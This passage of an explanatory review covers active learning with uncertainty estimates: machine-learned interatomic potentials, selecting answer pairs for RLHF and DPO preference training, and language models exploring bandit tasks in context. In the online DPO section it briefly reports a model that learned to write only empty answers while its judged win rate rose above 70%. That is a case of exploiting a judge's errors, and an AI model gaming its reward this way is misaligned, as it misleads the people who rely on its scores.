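### Steering the simulation towards uncertainty

An ordinary simulation spends most of its time in low-energy configurations, so it may never reach the rare ones that matter in a chemical reaction. Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, addressed this by adding a bias to the predicted energy:

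$$E_{\text{bias}}=A\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\rho^2}{2B^2}\right)-1\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the committee's energy predictions, divided by the square root of the number of atoms. The bias is 0 when the committee agrees and approaches $-A$ when it disagrees strongly, and $B$ sets how much disagreement this takes. Forces push atoms towards lower energy, so the bias pushes them towards configurations where the committee disagrees. The bias works like an exploration bonus, and the same uncertainty estimate determines when to request a label.

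For glycine, a small amino acid, Kulichenko and colleagues set $A$ to 15.4 kilocalories per mole and $B$ to 0.12. The bias then lowers the energy of a familiar shape with $\rho=0.024$ by 0.3, and that of an unfamiliar one with $\rho=0.35$ by 15.2. Rotating parts of the molecule requires crossing energy barriers of 2.5 to 3.5, so the bias can easily carry the molecule over them.

The program began with 125 labelled configurations and added 16 per round for 80 rounds. Each simulation stopped when $\rho$ reached 0.35. If this didn't happen within 200 picoseconds, the program labelled the most uncertain configuration encountered. The biased simulations at 350 kelvin collected 289 configurations from a high-energy region, compared with 105 without the bias. Heating the molecule to 1,000 kelvin produced 394 from that region, but too few low-energy configurations.

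Kulichenko and colleagues found that the model trained on unbiased simulations at 350 kelvin did slightly better than the one trained on biased simulations on a test set of mostly low-energy configurations. But the model trained on biased simulations did best when they tested each model on data collected by the other methods.

Kulichenko and colleagues also simulated acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can jump between two oxygen atoms. In half a nanosecond at 350 kelvin, the proton jumped 90 times with the bias and never without it. Heating the molecule to 620 kelvin without a bias gave 48 jumps, but also distorted the rest of the molecule more. They didn't retrain the model in this test, so these counts measure only exploration. They had also set $A$ to the model's estimate of the barrier, which may not be available for an unknown reaction.

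*Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks* (2021) describes a related method that skips the simulation and moves the atoms directly towards configurations with high uncertainty and low energy.

### Savings against other ways of choosing

Many studies compare active learning only with running DFT at every step, which makes almost any method look good. Chepkasov and colleagues say the field has no standard way to show that active learning beats a well-chosen random or diverse sample, though they describe some more informative comparisons.

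One is a 2017 test by Podryabinkin and Shapeev on 128 lithium atoms. Shapeev is also an author of the review. Their method measures how far a configuration lies outside the range of the training data. It needed about 50 additional DFT calculations to run a long simulation without failures. A baseline that added a configuration every 100 steps used 1,500, and its simulations still failed after about 150 picoseconds. In a separate test, raising the threshold cut the calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error barely changed, but the largest error rose.

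In a test on silicon that used 5% of the available data, selecting configurations by committee disagreement gave an energy error of 8.3 millielectronvolts per atom, compared with 10.6 for random selection. Fine-tuning a *foundation model*, which had been pretrained on a large database of materials, lowered the error to 3.9. As with images, pretraining can therefore help more than careful data selection.

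Choosing varied configurations can work as well as choosing those the model is most uncertain about. For titanium hydrides, the DIRECT method grouped candidates into clusters and sampled from each cluster in a single pass. A model built with 947 DFT calculations this way had an energy error only about 1 millielectronvolt per atom higher than one built with 2,077 calculations over 28 rounds of active learning. Chepkasov and colleagues also cite a case in which random selection beat active learning, and warn that seeking uncertainty alone can lead to distorted configurations irrelevant to the task.

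### Committees that agree and are wrong

In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks on several forms of carbon. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways, including dropout and different starting weights. Outside the training data, the estimated uncertainty often levelled off or fell as the errors grew. One possible reason, given in *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2022), is that all the networks can share the same bias.

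Kahle and Zipoli (2021), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, also found that ensembles were often overconfident and needed separate calibration for each material and type of network. But single-network methods aren't a reliable replacement. In *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023), ensembles generalised better than single-network methods across three datasets, and evidential regression was never the best choice.

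If the networks in the committee agree on a wrong prediction, the simulation can become unphysical without being flagged. DP-GEN's upper threshold catches unphysical configurations only when the networks disagree on them, and it may also discard rare configurations that are real. Steering the simulation towards uncertainty increases the risk of reaching unphysical configurations while the model is still poor, so Kulichenko and colleagues switched on their bias only in round 15.

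Low test errors don't rule out these failures. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study of 112 materials by Kang and colleagues. The models had very small test errors but got rare events wrong in about 9% of the materials. In copper iodide, the model missed a stable defect that should form by itself, and in another material it predicted a stable state that doesn't exist. A missed state is probably harder to discover through simulation than a false one, because the model's forces lead atoms only into states that the model predicts are stable. About 300 additional DFT calculations, chosen for high uncertainty but with a penalty for unrealistically high energies, corrected both errors.

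### Thresholds that do not transfer

A threshold that suits one system may not suit another. Kulichenko and colleagues started with 0.23, a value from earlier work on many molecules. For glycine alone, that threshold stopped simulations too early and produced too many similar configurations, so they raised it to 0.35.

Configurations with more atoms are also more likely to trigger a DFT calculation, because the highest of many values tends to be extreme, as with the winner's curse. If each atom in a familiar material has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 32-atom configuration triggers a calculation 3% of the time and a 1,000-atom configuration 63% of the time.

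Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026), in *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?*, found this pattern in real materials. The highest uncertainty of any atom rose with the size of the simulation in crystals without defects, but stayed about the same in a nickel-aluminium crystal with a vacancy. A large perfect crystal could therefore score as high as a small one with a defect. Averaging over all the atoms doesn't solve the problem, because one vacancy hardly changes the average in a large crystal.

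The most uncertain atoms in large perfect crystals had larger force errors, but labelling those crystals barely helped. Adding 500-atom perfect crystals to the training data reduced the committee's highest variance by only about 0.0001 (eV/Å)². Adding crystals of up to 256 atoms with vacancies reduced the variance for vacancies by about 0.01 (eV/Å)². Lortaraprasert and colleagues suggest that training averages the error over all atoms, so a few unusual ones in a large crystal have little influence. As with the unlearnable questions about photographs, the model is uncertain about these atoms and predicts them badly, but it learns little from ordinary training on their labels.

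### Why computed labels may be easier to use

None of these studies directly compares computed labels with human ones, so the reasons for active learning's better record here are inferences. DFT labels are consistent, whereas people may disagree about an ambiguous photograph. DFT labels also contain a lot of information, since one calculation on 48 atoms gives 144 force components as well as the total energy. And because a program can request DFT labels at any time, it can retrain the model after each one, which avoids filling a batch with nearly identical configurations.

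The relevance of the candidate configurations may matter even more. On-the-fly learning draws them from the simulation that the researcher wants to run, so it is less likely to label configurations that are irrelevant to the task. This advantage is weaker when researchers later use the model for a different simulation.

Even consistent labels can be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* (2026) notes that these models inherit the errors of their reference method, and that their uncertainty estimates measure only the difference from that method. In the copper test, the model's vacancy energy of 0.99 eV was close to the DFT value of 1.02 eV, but the experimental value was 1.29 eV. More labels from the same DFT method would not eliminate the difference between DFT and experiment.

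## Choosing which answers are compared when training language models

When a person picks the better of two chatbot answers, the choice carries at most one bit of information. Training a language model on human preferences can take tens of thousands of these choices, so a program that picks informative pairs of answers could save a lot of labelling.

### From choices to rewards

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A language model writes two answers to a *prompt* (a question or instruction), and a person picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices. Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

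$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B give A a 73% chance of being picked, and so do scores of 5 and 4. Training then widens the gap slightly if the person picks A, but narrows it by almost three times as much if the person picks B, because that choice was less expected.

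Even if the scores of 2 and 1 are exactly right, B wins 27% of the time. This remaining uncertainty about which answer wins is aleatoric, while uncertainty about the scores is epistemic.

In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model, now the policy, to write high-scoring answers more often. A penalty usually keeps it close to an earlier version of itself.

Most RLHF systems draw both answers at random from the language model. A program can instead have the model write many answers to the same prompt and choose which two to show. Researchers call this a *dueling bandit* problem, because the program observes only which of the two answers won, not the reward of either.

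### Four ways to pick from 100 answers

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared four rules for choosing pairs of answers at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model, generated 100 answers, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. The researchers kept Nano fixed and trained only the reward model, which for two of the rules was an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Nano.

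*Passive sampling* picks two answers at random. *Boltzmann exploration* uses a single reward model with no error bar and picks answers with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the model's score for the answer and $\tau$ is the temperature. A low temperature worked best, and at that setting the method mostly picks the highest-scoring answers.

The other two rules use the ensemble. Suppose it has only two members, which score four answers as follows:

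| Answer | Score from member 1 | Score from member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| C | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −3.0 |

*Infomax* picks the pair for which the predicted choice varies most across the ensemble. One member predicts a 60% chance that A beats B, and the other predicts 40%. For C beating D, they predict 12% and 88%. Infomax therefore picks C and D, although both members rank these as the two worst answers.

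*Double Thompson sampling* draws one ensemble member at random and picks the answer that member ranks highest. It then keeps drawing until a member ranks a different answer highest, and picks that one too. Here it always picks A and B, the only answers that might be the best.

The choices came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices that the AI company Anthropic had collected. It predicted the human choice correctly in about 75% of new comparisons. When the simulator labeled the same pair twice, the two labels matched only 62% of the time on average, so a lot of the uncertainty about any one label was aleatoric.

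To test a reward model, Dwaracherla and colleagues used it to pick the best of 100 new answers from Nano. They then measured the *win rate*, the simulator's average probability of preferring that answer to an ordinary one from Nano.

Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate, and it matched the result of 30,000 passive comparisons with about a tenth as many. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule tested that didn't use an uncertainty estimate, but it fell well short of double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well at first and later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting for information that didn't help to find good answers, a weakness BALD also showed with irrelevant images.

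The error bar helped on one prompt where the simulator preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. At some points in training, the ensemble's average prediction wrongly favoured the second answer, but its error bar still included the possibility that the first was better, so the ensemble kept collecting data and corrected the mistake. The reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration made the same mistake and never corrected it.

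After 40,000 comparisons, the single reward model and the ensemble predicted individual choices about equally well. The ensemble was much better at predicting several choices jointly, an ability Osband and colleagues had linked to good decisions.

### Updating the language model as choices arrive

In 2024, the language model that wrote the answers stayed fixed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also at Google DeepMind, let it learn during the experiment. They used a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and maths, with one comparison per prompt. They compared four methods:

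| Method | Model that writes the answers | Pair compared |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Two random answers |
| Periodic | A model retrained every 25,600 choices | Two random answers |
| Online | The current model, updated every 64 choices | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated every 64 choices | The most uncertain pair out of 16 |

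The information-directed method repeats these steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the choice for every pair.
3. The program picks the pair with the largest variance in these predictions, and the simulator chooses between the two answers.
4. The reward model and its ensemble learn from the 64 new choices.
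5. The language model learns from the updated reward model.

This is the infomax criterion again. It differs from Russo and Van Roy's similarly named information-directed sampling, which weighs regret against information about the best action. Infomax considers neither regret nor which answer is best.

The ensemble is an epistemic neural network with fixed random priors. All 100 members together increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

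For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Choosing between those would give the reward model almost no information. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

A separate problem with earlier online methods was that performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate by adding a small positive number, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to the signal the language model gets for each answer. If the reward model gives one answer a 60% chance of beating another, the signal without a nudge is $0.6-0.5=0.1$ for the first answer and $-0.1$ for the second. With a nudge of 0.01, for example, the signals become 0.11 and −0.09.

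### How much of the gain came from uncertainty

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction reflects both updating the language model as choices are collected and using uncertainty, since the offline method does neither.

The online method trains in much the same way as the information-directed method, with 16 answers per prompt, but it compares a random pair of them. It did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved the results further, so uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The information-directed method also had a more complex main reward network than the others, but Asghari and colleagues report that such a network didn't help the other methods.

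They also project that a million choices would do the work of a billion in offline training, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation from the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac na\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ choices, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. A billion choices is 5,000 times as many as the offline experiment used. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold. The projection is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the fit.

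As in 2024, all the choices were simulated, this time by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The same simulator calculated the win rates, so an answer that exploited one of its quirks would have counted as an improvement. Its choices also followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the reward model being trained was fitting that same formula. This match made good uncertainty estimates easier to get, as it had with Chapelle and Li's simulated ad clicks.

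Other researchers can't fully check the paper's result. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce it, and the prompts come from an internal collection.

### Infomax in 2024 and 2026

Infomax performed clearly worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024, but it was part of a very successful method in 2026. The 2026 experiments didn't include double Thompson sampling, which might have done even better. Several differences between the experiments could also have helped infomax, but nobody has tested them separately.

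In the 2024 work, the 100 candidates always came from the same model, so there were always poor answers for infomax to compare. In the 2026 work, the language model improved as it learned, so poor answers should have become rarer, leaving infomax fewer chances to waste a comparison on them.

The two experiments also used the reward model differently. In the 2024 experiment, it only had to find the best of 100 answers, so knowing whether C was better than D had no direct value. In the 2026 experiment, it also had to identify bad answers, because about three-quarters of the pairs used to train the language model matched a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. These pairs needed no new choices from the simulator.

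A third difference is the reward model's memory. The 2024 reward model trained only on the latest 3,200 comparisons, so comparisons between poor answers could push more useful ones out of its training data. It could also adjust only its small networks on top of Nano. The 2026 reward model could adjust the whole network, which may have reduced competition between the two kinds of comparison.

### Pairs with a large gap in quality

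*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), however, found in its experiments that choosing pairs by either infomax or double Thompson sampling produced worse training data for language models than choosing them at random.

They mainly used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula to an implicit score

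$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current model's probability of writing answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely, its score is 0.30. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

The candidate answers came from 30 language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered about 60,000 prompts, and a large language model judged the answers instead of a person. An ensemble on top of an existing reward model estimated the uncertainty.

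Melikidze and colleagues proposed two new rules. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) pairs the best answer in one random draw of the scores with the worst answer in another. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in score, measured from the top of one answer's error bar to the bottom of the other's. In the example with four answers, both rules would compare A or B with C or D.

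The table shows how much an 8-billion-parameter model improved after training on each dataset. The DPO column gives the average gain on four benchmarks, and the last column gives the gain on a benchmark for reward models. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Pair it picks | Gain with DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Two random answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
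| Double Thompson sampling | Two possible best answers | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its toughest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| MaxMin | The judge's best and worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | A possible best and a possible worst answer | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

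With DPO, the three standard dueling-bandit rules (infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB) did worse than random selection. For reward models, infomax did about as well as random selection and the other two did worse.

Double Thompson sampling selected pairs of high-scoring answers, as its designers intended. On the judge's scale of 1 to 5, the chosen answers averaged 4.86 and the rejected answers 4.58. But DPO then trains the model away from an answer that is almost as good as the chosen one. With DRTS, the chosen answers averaged 4.75 and the rejected answers 1.97. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a large gap gives a less noisy training signal.

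Infomax mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict. The answers it chose averaged 3.67, lower than with any other rule. This is the same behaviour as comparing C with D.

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 pairs selected at random or by the standard dueling-bandit rules. The paper's figure of one-sixth of the data comes from this comparison. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

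The advantage for reward models is also less certain than it appears in the table. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two new rules with five random seeds. With DPO, the average gains were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still far above random selection. With reward models, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, practically the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the table. The researchers didn't repeat random selection, so its average across seeds is unknown.

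### How much the ensemble contributed

DeltaQwen, which uses no uncertainty estimate, had the highest average with DPO. It always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and treats the larger model's answer as the better one. Much of its lead came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. On the other three, DRTS had a slightly higher average gain (0.083 compared with 0.077). DeltaQwen was also by far the worst rule for training reward models, and it did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

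MaxMin doesn't use an uncertainty estimate either, but the judge must score all 30 answers to each prompt. DRTS got similar results from only two judgements per prompt, because its ensemble predicted which answers would be good and bad.

These results show that predicting the scores is useful. They don't show that the error bars help, because none of the rules simply took the answers with the highest and lowest predicted scores. Comparing such a rule with DeltaUCB would show what the error bars add.

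The saving also applies only to judging the answers, because all 30 models still answered every prompt, which took a lot of computation. The range of quality in the pool mattered more than the number of models. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did nearly as well as all 30, while a pool of only the 15 largest did much worse.

### When the closest pairs are the most useful

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) recommends collecting most labels on pairs where either answer might win, because a pair with an obvious winner needs few labels. This is nearly the opposite of choosing pairs with a large gap. The goal is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, including pairs of poor answers.

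Much of the earlier work that Zhao and Jun review borrows its rules from optimal experimental design. In 2023, for example, Mehta and colleagues treated collecting preferences as a contextual dueling bandit problem, and Das and colleagues later chose pairs of answers with a rule that reduces the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Zhao and Jun object that such rules use the width of an error bar but not its position.

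Suppose the score difference for one pair is somewhere between 0.5 and 4, and for another between −0.5 and 0.5. The first error bar is much wider, but the first answer in that pair wins wherever the true value lies. The winner of the second pair is still unknown. Zhao and Jun therefore score each pair by

$$\text{half-width of the error bar}-|\text{estimated difference}|$$

which is $1.75-2.25=-0.5$ for the first pair and $0.5-0=0.5$ for the second. The program asks about the second pair. Infomax would ask about the first, because the predicted chance of winning ranges from 62% to 98% there and only from 38% to 62% for the second.

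They prove how many labels this can save in a simple case with $d$ unrelated pairs. One pair has a small score difference $\epsilon$, and the rest have a difference of 1. A rule based only on the width of the error bars needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one. Their rule needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

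Close pairs are also statistically informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice gives information about the score difference in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the first answer's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and only 0.02 if one answer wins 98% of the time. A pair with a large gap can therefore be nearly useless for measuring rewards, even when it is excellent for training a language model with DPO.

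Zhao and Jun report that their rules beat existing ones on real preference data and on synthetic data. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

### Random pairs from the current model

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the language model being trained writes the candidate answers. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and about 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to GPT-5.

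The experiments covered 27 combinations of model, goal and judge, with three runs of each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and active selection in 10. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training with random selection but only 49.0% after training with active selection, so active selection didn't improve the model by this measure.

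Each cycle of collecting labels and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The difference matters most when another model provides the labels within seconds. If people provide them, three extra minutes of computing may be a small part of the total time.

Active selection seemed to prevent some collapses. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with random selection, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. In one collapse, the model ended up writing only empty answers while its win rate rose above 70%, an extreme case of exploiting a judge's errors.

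With only three runs per method, a single collapse can account for most of a 9.6-point average loss. The pattern also reversed when Llama-3.2-3B learned to follow instructions with DeBERTa as the judge. In that setting, active selection lost an average of 9.4 points and random selection gained 1.1, so active selection doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

The selection rule had two steps, and neither measured epistemic uncertainty. It first kept the prompts for which the language model's answers had the highest entropy. But a request for a cat's name has many good answers, so the entropy can be high even if the model has nothing left to learn about that request. The rule then took the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implicit score, which comes without an estimate of its uncertainty. These results are therefore little evidence of how well an ensemble would have worked. Oh and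 colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method.

### What could reconcile the findings

The studies used their labels for different purposes. DPO trains the language model on the same pairs that the judge compares, so each pair needs a clear winner. Asghari and colleagues trained the reward model on uncertain pairs, then trained the language model mostly on pairs with large predicted gaps. This difference may explain why infomax worked for them but failed with DPO. The explanation also fits the ActiveUltraFeedback result that infomax did no worse than random selection for reward models.

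The candidate answers also came from different sources. Answers from both tiny and very large models are likely to differ widely in quality, which helps a rule that favours large gaps. Oh and colleagues also favoured large gaps, but all their answers to a prompt came from one small model, so the real differences in quality were probably smaller. This could explain why favouring large gaps helped in one study and not in the other.

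In the 2024 DeepMind study, double Thompson sampling clearly beat the best rule that used only a reward model's predicted scores, so the uncertainty estimate helped there. ActiveUltraFeedback didn't include such a rule, and two of its rules without an uncertainty estimate, DeltaQwen and MaxMin, did about as well with DPO as DRTS and DeltaUCB. Melikidze and colleagues got a negative result with the standard rules even though they used an ensemble, so those rules probably failed because they selected for the wrong kind of comparison. The negative result from Oh and colleagues has a different explanation, which is that they had no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

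The savings are also hard to compare because the baselines differ. The tenfold saving in 2026 is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random pairs from a model that was already learning online. The closest equivalent in the DeepMind study is the smaller gap between its online and information-directed methods.

A more direct test would use the same candidates and ensemble for every rule, and compare each rule with random pairs from the current model. It would also need human choices, because the DeepMind, ActiveUltraFeedback and online DPO experiments relied on simulators or AI judges. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores can represent that. An ensemble's estimated uncertainty could then shrink even though its scores don't describe what people want.

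## Language models as explorers

In the preference studies, a separate program chose which answers to compare. A language model can also make such choices itself. The simplest test is a bandit problem written into the prompt. The model reads how several slot machines have paid so far and chooses which one to play next. Its weights stay fixed, so it can learn only from the prompt. Researchers call this *in-context* learning.

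### Five buttons and 100 presses

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave this test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The slot machines were five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the other four 40% of the time. A run normally lasted 100 presses.

The prompt had 32 designs, one for each combination of five either/or choices. The story could be about buttons or advertisements. The prompt could include or omit a hint that exploring matters. It could list every past result, or only the number of presses and the average payout for each button. The model could be told to choose one button or give a probability for each, and to answer directly or write out its reasoning first (*chain-of-thought*).

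Most designs led to *suffix failures*, in which the model stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it. This can start easily, because the best button pays nothing on its first press 40% of the time. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 ignored the best button for the whole second half in 5 of 10 runs. A greedy program, which always presses the button with the best average so far, did the same in 48% of runs, compared with 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling. A few designs led to the opposite failure, in which the model was still pressing all the buttons about equally often at the end.

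The problem wasn't visible in total reward after 100 presses. GPT-4's median reward with the plainest prompt was higher than Thompson sampling's, probably because the lucky runs settled on the best button early and wasted few presses on the others. In a test with 500 presses, over 60% of runs failed and the average reward was clearly lower.

The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of past results and a repeated request to reason first. Over 200 presses, it had suffix failures in about 3% of 40 runs, compared with 12% when the prompt listed every result instead of the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a summary is easy to write for five buttons, but not for a task where situations rarely repeat.

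### Newer models on similar tests

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports a similar test, run for 500 steps with Llama-3.1 8B, a small model. *Temperature* sets how randomly the model picks each word.

| Method | Runs with no best choice in the second half | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1% | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 25.7 |
| Greedy program | 47% | 48.5 |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 90.0 |
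| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 34.6 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 28.7 |

At the usual temperatures, the model did much worse than the greedy program. A high temperature fixed the suffix failures but led to more invalid answers. Raising the temperature is also a crude way to explore, because two differently worded answers can mean the same action. DORA instead prompts the model for a list of different actions, scores them by the probabilities the model gives their words, and uses the scores to pick one at random. In this test the randomness shrank on a fixed schedule, so DORA explored early whether or not the model was uncertain.

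Larger models do better, but the names of the options can mislead them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three models on problems with three options worth 75, 50 and 25. They scaled regret so that 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 the worst. When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B scored about 0.15, the same as UCB1. OLMo-3.1 32B scored between 0.29 and 0.47.

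The researchers then named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". Regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90 for Qwen, depending on the story in the prompt, and to between 0.79 and 1.00 for OLMo. These labels affected Gemini much less, with regret of 0.17 to 0.27, but its regret was 0.56 in a clothing task where descriptive names pointed to the wrong item. The rewards in these tests had no noise, so trying each option once would have identified the best one, but the models often didn't do this.

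The language models also explored substantially more when the rewards were negative, which made them less likely to stick with an option that had an attractive name. Subtracting 100 from every reward gives −25, −50 and −75 but leaves the differences between the options unchanged, so UCB1 makes the same choices once it has tried each option.

Written reasoning helps, but it seems to help more with interpreting evidence than with gathering it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two skills with a game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show it 50% of the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, which earn nothing, and must then name the 90% button. Replacing the player's final guess with the best possible guess from the same presses shows how much of the shortfall came from poorly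 chosen presses.

People named the right button in about 61% of games, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Perfect play reaches 67.8%. On average, extended reasoning cut the losses from poor guesses by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from poor presses by only 3.0. Several models guessed at least as well as people did, but all of them were worse at choosing which buttons to press.

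Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, found a similar limit. With two slot machines and fixed average payouts, reasoning models explored uncertain options about as much as people did. With four machines whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, the models explored less effectively than people, although their regret was sometimes comparable to people's.

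Language models also settle too early in search tasks. In one task from *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. With 36 queries, GPT-5 without its reasoning mode reached 85% of the maximum. A short program that spread 80% of its queries over the whole range and used the rest near the best point found reached 94%. In a tree of hidden rewards with tempting dead ends, the scores were 58% and 94%.

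Splitting a fixed number of queries between several independent runs improved the models' results. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting can't help a player who searches optimally, so the models were wasting queries in their single long runs. None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may explore better.

### Training on a bandit algorithm's choices

One possible fix is to give the model a good exploration rule. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model repeatedly chose which of two other models to delegate work to, and got stuck on the worse one in 50% of runs. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt lowered this to 23.3%. The model still could not calculate the UCB scores reliably, but when a calculator supplied them, it never got stuck, and its regret was 9.9, compared with 9.8 for UCB itself.

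Training can build the rule into the model. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen 2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the supervised version, the model learned to reproduce 32,000 UCB decisions with the calculations written out. In one reinforcement learning version, the model got a reward of 1 for making the same choice as UCB and 0 otherwise, and its reasoning was unconstrained. Other reinforcement learning versions based the reward on the slot machine's payouts or the regret of each choice.

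The trained models had regret comparable to UCB and Thompson sampling, even in runs six times as long as those in training. Training with reinforcement learning generalized to other kinds of slot machine more reliably than supervised training did. But the trained models were more likely to abandon the best option early than the same models before training. Some that had learned from UCB's choices did better than UCB on average because they dropped options after a few poor results, which works well in most short runs but very badly in a few.

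The teacher was fairly greedy because it used the index $\text{mean}+C\sqrt{\ln t/n}$ with $C=0.5$, while UCB1 uses $C=\sqrt2$. In an example from the paper, after 20 tries in total, one option has averaged 1.015 over 7 tries and another has returned −0.249 on its only try. With $C=0.5$, their indices are 1.34 and 0.62, so the teacher stays with the first. With $C=\sqrt2$, they are 1.94 and 2.20, so UCB1 would try the second again.

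*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own written reasoning increased its exploration and narrowed the gap between its reasoning and its actions. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because a model can try more options than before training and still abandon them too soon. Average regret alone is therefore a poor test of either method.

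### Posterior sampling in words

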